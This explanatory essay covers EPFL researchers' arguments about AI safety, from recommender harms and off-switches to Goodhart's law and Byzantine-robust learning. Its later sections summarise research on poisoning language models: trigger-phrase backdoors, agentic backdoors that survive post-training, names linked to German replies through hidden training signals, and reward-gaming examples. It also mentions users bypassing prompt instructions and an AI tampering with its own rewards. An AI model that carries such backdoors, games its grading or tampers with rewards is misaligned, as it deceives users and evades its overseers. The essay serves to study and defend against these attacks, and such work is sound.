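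Their case for urgency starts with recommender systems, which they considered probably the most powerful AI of the time. YouTube's two billion users watched an average of half an hour a day each, more than a billion hours in total, and 70% of views came from recommendations. The book links recommenders to the spread of anti-vaccine beliefs and the stigmatisation of minorities in Myanmar, which it describes as side effects of maximising attention. In EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, El Mhamdi compared the fear of an AI that nobody can switch off with the millions of people who already cannot turn off their smartphones.

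El Mhamdi and Hoang thought AI could not be slowed down much. Companies and governments have financial and political reasons to continue, and the possible benefits for health and energy give people moral reasons as well. Safety measures must therefore be light enough a burden for the leading developers to accept. This counts against some of the laboratory's own work. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2018) cites the interruptibility paper among proposals that restrict how an agent learns, and warns that developers may find such restrictions too burdensome.

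The book also put the chance of human-level AI by 2025 at 1% or more, and treated that as enough to justify serious concern. Human-level AI did not arrive by then, but this is hardly evidence against the forecast, since someone who gives an event a 1% chance expects it not to happen.

An off switch for AI may be hard to use when it is needed. Stopping YouTube's recommender, for example, would probably require persuading much of the company's board. The switch may also be too easy to use at other times, because a hacker or a tired, drunk or blackmailed engineer could press it. Security engineers treat such a switch as a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. El Mhamdi and Hoang concluded that AI should be safe "despite humans".

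The 2017 paper assumes that people should be able to interrupt an agent and studies only what the agent learns from being interrupted. Its protection against malicious operators is therefore limited, since they cannot corrupt the agent's value estimates but can still stop the agent whenever they like. A safely interruptible system is also as vulnerable to a stolen password as any other. Letting people interrupt a system is compatible with guarding against malicious operators if the power to stop it is shared, for example by requiring several people to agree. That would reduce the risk from one bad engineer but make an emergency stop slower, and the interruptibility theorems don't help determine how many people should have to agree.

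In the second half of the book, El Mhamdi and Hoang discuss the objective that an AI pursues. They call alignment, meaning that this objective reflects human values, "nearly a necessary and sufficient condition" for making powerful AI robustly beneficial. An AI might tamper with the mechanism that computes its rewards, so they want rewards that give it a reason to protect and improve that mechanism. Finally, they discuss decentralisation. Large systems already run on many machines so that one crash does not stop them, and this raises the problem of Byzantine failures again.

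The draft title was "AI kills", followed by a milder subtitle. The authors admitted that it was clickbait but thought they could justify it in a three-minute conversation. Forum readers objected that it would attract unproductive, politicised debate and people less interested in sober discussion, so the authors kept only the subtitle. EPFL announced an English edition for 2020, but it seems never to have appeared. The Robustly Beneficial Wiki, which the authors' discussion group at EPFL maintained, lists it as pending.

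### Tournesol and later public work

Hoang next tried to build an alternative to the recommenders he criticised. He told VentureBeat (*Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*) that the project, Tournesol, grew out of five years of discussions at EPFL, and that he and his friends founded a non-profit association for it in April 2021. The paper *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) starts from the principle that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, so the platform collects its own data. Contributors use a slider to indicate which of two videos should be widely recommended and, if they wish, which does better on nine other criteria, such as reliability.

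Its scoring method limits the influence of hyperactive accounts like those in El Mhamdi's example. A contributor who has compared a video $R$ times gets a weight of $R/(R+3)$ on its score. Three comparisons give half the maximum influence, nine give three quarters, and a thousand give slightly less than the maximum. The contributor pulls the video's public score towards their own with a force equal to that weight, however extreme their opinion. With many active contributors, these pulls balance at the median. A further term pulls every score towards zero. With the 2021 settings, a video that only one person had rated could not score above 0.5.

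Limiting each account's influence is useless if one person can open thousands of accounts. Tournesol therefore gave full influence to people with email addresses from organisations it trusted, such as EPFL and the World Health Organization. Gmail addresses did not qualify, and Hoang and colleagues conceded that the rule excluded most potential contributors. They also expected too many of the participants to be young, male and technically minded, and considered giving more votes to under-represented groups.

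Hoang returned to recommenders in a second French book, *La dictature des algorithmes* (2024), written with Jean-Lou Fourquet. In a 2026 essay, *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*, he cites an experiment in which a browser extension reordered users' feeds on X. After a week, seeing more or fewer hostile posts had changed people's feelings towards their political opponents as much as those feelings ordinarily change in three years in the United States. The experiment is good evidence that ranking matters, but it does not show that the platforms' own rankings caused the wars, depression and democratic decline that the essay also discusses. Some of Hoang's evidence for those claims is only correlation. He answers that companies keep the decisive data secret, and he recommends public-interest alternatives, including his own.

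Guerraoui has made a narrower case. In 2025 he gave a keynote, *The AI Paradox: Safety vs Performance*, at Insomni'hack, a Swiss security conference, and a month later he explained his concerns in an interview with EPFL. In the interview, he considered a poor film recommendation harmless but worried about mistakes in cancer diagnosis, cars and aeroplanes. He called existing AI an "animal circus" that was not ready for such work, and feared that only big accidents would convince the public and policymakers. He suggested that Switzerland could certify AI systems with software such as ByzFL.

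### When the majority has the wrong objective

Robust aggregation protects a system from a deviating minority, but the majority's objective may still be bad. Definitions of robustness measure how far the result lies from what the honest workers alone would have produced. If every honest worker computes how to increase watch time, a perfectly robust system will increase it as effectively as those workers would have alone. This objection matters less for Guerraoui's examples, because doctors largely agree on what a correct diagnosis is. It is most serious for recommenders, the main example in El Mhamdi and Hoang's argument.

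Hoang writes in his roadmap, revised in 2020, that a well-designed optimiser is "no guarantee of safety or alignment". He divides the problem into collecting data, inferring the state of the world, judging how desirable that state is, setting rewards and choosing actions. Byzantine resilience helps to filter poisoned data, and it protects the rewards if many machines compute them and attackers control only some of those machines. In this scheme, robustness protects a good objective from sabotage, but people still have to find that objective.

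Hoang looks to social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences. One option is to score each outcome by its median rating, which a minority of extreme voters cannot move far. But the median voter can be wrong, as Hoang illustrates with changed attitudes to slavery and homosexuality. He therefore wants systems to learn "volitions", or what people would prefer to prefer. For example, someone may click on a cat video while wishing they preferred mathematics. He offers no tested way to distinguish volitions from preferences, and calls the question neglected.

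Any objective that people write down will also be imperfect, and strong optimisation can make a small imperfection serious. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) modelled this as $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the true goal and $\xi$ an error independent of $G$. They found that whether $M$ still tracks $G$ among the options that score highest on $M$ depends on how common very large errors are.

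A short calculation shows why. An option with true value $g$ passes a high threshold $m$ only if its error exceeds $m-g$. If errors follow an exponential distribution, the average amount by which they exceed that level is the same for every $g$, so above the threshold a higher score says nothing about true value. If they follow a power law, with $\mathbb{P}(\xi > x)$ proportional to $x^{-k}$ and $k > 1$, the errors that pass average $\frac{k}{k-1}(m-g)$, and the average score of the options that pass is

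$$g + \frac{k}{k-1}(m-g) = \frac{km - g}{k-1},$$

which falls as $g$ rises. Among the top scorers, the better options now have the lower scores. For a recommender, the videos with the most extreme watch times would mostly be those that hold attention for reasons unrelated to their value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derived a rule of thumb for errors of this kind. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A correlation of 0.99 would be ample if errors were normally distributed, so the warning depends on whether real errors have heavy tails. The 2024 paper gives reasons to expect heavy tails where an algorithm changes its own users' preferences, but its evidence for this is a very simplified simulation. According to a footnote, Google delayed the paper's publication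 while one of its authors worked there, because the text used YouTube as an example. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error and the goal are independent.

Hoang proposes to address Goodhart's law by continually correcting the AI's objective, ideally by giving the AI an incentive to help improve it. He calls designing such incentives an open problem. Upgrades also carry a Byzantine risk, because malicious components could behave well until there were enough of them to take over.

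Tournesol puts part of this programme into practice by replacing watch time with considered judgments. But the objection then applies to the contributors, most of whom may also be wrong. Hoang and colleagues concede that no algorithm can protect against a majority of malicious sources, and they propose, as El Mhamdi did, to give experts more votes in their own fields. Somebody then has to decide who the experts are. Tournesol's managers already made a similar decision when they drew up the list of trusted email domains by hand, so the system depends on their judgment as well as its mathematics. Reliable scores are still not a safe objective, because a recommender trained on them could run into Goodhart's law. Hoang and colleagues consider avoiding this arguably the hardest problem the project raises.

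## The argument that large models cannot be both accurate and secure

In September 2022, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Hoang and five co-authors posted *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, which they revised in May 2023. They survey mathematical limits on machine learning and conclude that large models are very unlikely to combine high accuracy with strong security guarantees. By security they mean protection against poisoning and leaks of personal information.

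The argument starts from the training data, which is mostly text written by internet users, including fake accounts and propagandists. Large models achieve high accuracy partly by memorising this text, including rare and private details. Users also differ in language, style and opinion, so a developer cannot assume that an unusual contribution is false.

This heterogeneity matters most to the argument. El Mhamdi and his co-authors accept that training can resist poisoning if most users are honest, each supplies enough data and all honest data come from the same distribution. But they consider the assumption of a single distribution dangerously unrealistic for language. Krum's guarantee relied on a similar assumption about honest workers.

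### Training as repeated averaging

A model's total error is the sum of its errors on each user's data, so every training step follows the average of $n$ vectors, one per user. In the simplest learning problem, each user $i$ holds a vector $x_i$ and training minimises $\sum_i \|\theta - x_i\|^2$. The solution is the average of the $x_i$. A method that secures every learning problem must secure this one too, so any limit on estimating averages also limits learning in general. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) proved that learning together is equivalent to a form of agreement on the honest participants' average.

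However, this argument rules out only a method that works for all learning problems. A particular problem, such as predicting text, may be easier to secure than the hardest case.

### From false gradients to false data

The theory is also about gradients, whereas users actually supply data, as in El Mhamdi's video example. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) tried to close this gap in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. They studied systems that learn a personal model for each user and a shared model that stays close to the personal ones. Under their conditions, if an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending false gradients, they can also steer it as close as they like to that target by supplying false data.

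The proof first shows that if the false gradients converge to a fixed vector, some false personal model would produce almost the same vector. The attacker then labels many examples with that false model, and the system learns it from those examples, as it would learn any honest user's model.

In one test, ten honest users each had 6,000 handwritten digits, and an attacker tried to make the shared model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded with 2,000 fabricated examples because the system penalised the squared distance between personal and shared models, so a more extreme personal model pulled the shared model harder. When the researchers penalised the unsquared distance instead, which limits each user's pull much as Tournesol does, the gradient version of the attack failed.

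The theorem requires each user's error function to be convex, which roughly means shaped like a single bowl, and a user who supplies enough data to end up with a personal model close to the one they want. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved this second condition for linear and logistic regression, but deep neural networks generally fall outside the theorem. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters without changing what it computes, so no single set of parameters is the one a user wants. The theorem still covers the last layer of a network if the other layers are already trained and fixed, but not the pretraining of a language model.

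The theorem also doesn't limit how much false data an attacker needs. In linear regression one example is enough, but its size must grow with the number of users, and a basic outlier check could catch it. With examples of ordinary size, the attack in the paper needs a number of them that grows as $n^2$, roughly a trillion for a platform with a million users. A survey, *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), presents the two kinds of attack as equivalent without mentioning the convexity condition.

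### Ten users, two of them poisoners

Suppose ten users each submit a number. Eight submit −1 and two submit +1, and the server knows that two of the ten are poisoners but not which two. If the poisoners sent the +1s, the honest average is −1. If they instead sent two of the −1s, the honest users sent six −1s and two +1s, and their average is −0.5.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same estimate. The two possible answers are 0.5 apart, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.25 in one case. The best choice is −0.75, which is wrong by 0.25 in both. The median, −1, is exactly right in the first case but wrong by 0.5 in the second. The plain average, −0.6, is wrong by 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

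In general, suppose users' vectors may lie anywhere within a distance $\Delta$ of the origin. Put $n-f$ of them at $-\Delta$ along some direction and $f$ at $+\Delta$. The two possible honest averages are then $2f\Delta/(n-f)$ apart, so no method can guarantee an error below

$$\frac{f}{n-f}\,\Delta .$$

With $n = 10$, $f = 2$ and $\Delta = 1$, this gives 0.25. More computing power would not help, because the server lacks the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

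The privacy argument is similar. Differential privacy requires that removing one user's data hardly changes the model. In the worst case, this forces a squared error of order $d\Delta^2/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the strictness of the privacy requirement. If $\Delta$ grows as $\sqrt{d}$, an accurate model needs far more users than parameters, which is impossible with a trillion parameters.

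### A squared error of one million

El Mhamdi and his co-authors illustrate the poisoning bound with a model of $10^{12}$ parameters and one malicious user in a thousand. The squared error then cannot be guaranteed to fall below $10^6$, which corresponds to an error of about 1,000. They also assume that the space has a radius $\Delta$ of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 1,000,000, so this error is about one thousandth of the radius. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.001 on each parameter, where honest users may differ by about 1.

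The number of parameters cancels out of this comparison. A model with a hundred parameters would have the same relative error, so the bound gives no reason to think that large models are proportionally worse than small ones. The bound also does not describe how an error of one thousandth would affect the model's behaviour. Such an error might be harmless, or it might be enough to change the answers on one subject. Real methods may have much larger errors, since the bound is only a minimum.

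The bound also describes a worst case, because it applies to methods that must work for every possible arrangement of honest vectors, including one in which they sit at opposite ends of the permitted range. Statisticians get better results with stronger assumptions. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), by Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, describes efficient methods that tolerate a constant fraction of corrupted data in any dimension, provided that the honest data follow a suitable distribution. El Mhamdi and his co-authors cite a survey of this literature, Diakonikolas and Kane's *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019). They would answer that human language does not follow such a distribution, which is plausible, but real users are not arranged in the worst possible way either.

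Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper. The closest thing to one is the laboratory's own *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), in which Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues called the established lower bounds for heterogeneous data "essentially vacuous" and said that they differed greatly from experimental results. Three of the five had also co-written the 2022 paper. They objected that the usual measure of heterogeneity excluded even basic problems such as least-squares regression. Using a more realistic measure, they proved a new lower bound, which shows that heterogeneity is still a real limit, and gave a method that matches it. They also found that training can break down before half of the participants are malicious.

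### Patches, fine-tuning and a moratorium

El Mhamdi and his co-authors call attempts to correct a model's faults after training "alchemical fixes", because they sometimes work but nobody can say when they will fail. Hand-written corrections cover only the cases that somebody noticed. For example, translation software received a fix for gendered pronouns in Turkish in 2018, but the same problem appeared in Hungarian in 2021. Instructions placed before a user's prompt are also unreliable, since users have bypassed them by asking the model to ignore them. The co-authors think that fine-tuning on smaller, more reliable datasets does reduce harm, but a fine-tuned model may still behave badly when given an unexpected prompt.

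They therefore called for a moratorium on deploying and commercialising large AI models at scale, objecting especially to rushed deployment. They also asked regulators to presume that such models break the law until their developers prove otherwise, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. This went further than El Mhamdi and Hoang's book, which held that AI could not be slowed much, although a moratorium on deployment would still allow research. The bounds alone do not justify the demand, because they show only that certain guarantees are impossible. Whether a product without those guarantees should be sold depends on its risks and benefits, and on who should have to prove them.

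No general moratorium followed, and companies deployed larger models, including agents that edit files and run commands. A poisoned model can therefore now do damage directly as well as through what it writes.

### Experiments on language models

Researchers have since tested parts of the argument on language models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on a web page would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one open data pipeline. Together, these figures imply that an attacker who tried every page would get a comment into the training data through about 0.13% of them, roughly twice Wikipedia's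 share of the documents in that pipeline's dataset. The study supports the premise that strangers can get text into training data, at least where developers use similar filters.

An attacker may need little text to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

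This is strong evidence that a tiny minority can compromise a large model, but the bound does not explain it. At that share, the bound implies a minimum error of less than two millionths of the radius, and this minimum shrinks as clean data grow. In the experiment, the number of poisoned documents mattered, but their share hardly did. The models also behaved normally without the trigger, so a model can be both accurate and insecure. However, the experiment gives no reason to think that a less accurate model would be safer.

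Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how poisoning affects accuracy by training matching models with and without a share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted text and comparing how well they predicted clean text. The loss of quality was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^a$, where $a$ was not a whole number and rose with model size. They proved that $a$ would normally be 2 in a smooth problem. The squared error in the poisoning bound also grows as $f^2$ when $f$ is small. Their simplified model, in which rare examples carry much of the information, gives exponents below 2, so light poisoning does more harm than a square law predicts. But the damage still shrinks towards zero as the corrupted share does, so this kind of corruption makes a model gradually worse without ruling out high accuracy.

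The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Graf and colleagues trained models on data in which 0.1% of the text favoured one company over a rival. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred that company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning reduced the poisoned model's figure to 54.0%, against 51.3% for the clean model, but smaller models kept more of the bias. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a hidden trigger survived clean post-training and did not reduce normal capability. The effect was stronger in larger models, tested up to four billion parameters. The results may differ because Graf and colleagues planted a general preference, while Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a response to a trigger. Fine-tuning can remove a lot of poison but does not guarantee that none is left, as the 2022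 paper held.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a poisoning attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists in response to requests from a "Michael". The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, requested under other names or none, to the training data, the model gave German answers to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

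They suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned examples, the name and the task always occur together, so training on them does little to link German to the name. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or the German influence, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Training on examples of a model gaming its grading criteria raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.3% to only 6.7%, measured under the prompt used with those examples. The rate was 15.7% when four fifths of the training set were clean answers to similar tasks, but 6.0% when the clean data were mathematics problems.

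The theory of averages would suggest the opposite, since adding 90 honest users to the ten in the earlier example lowers the minimum error from 0.25 to about 0.02. The bound is still correct, but it applies to distance from an average, and a model can stay close to the average while learning to misbehave on one kind of prompt. Clarke and colleagues' result also means a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data on its own may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. They have not tested pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models, so it is not yet known whether the effect occurs there.
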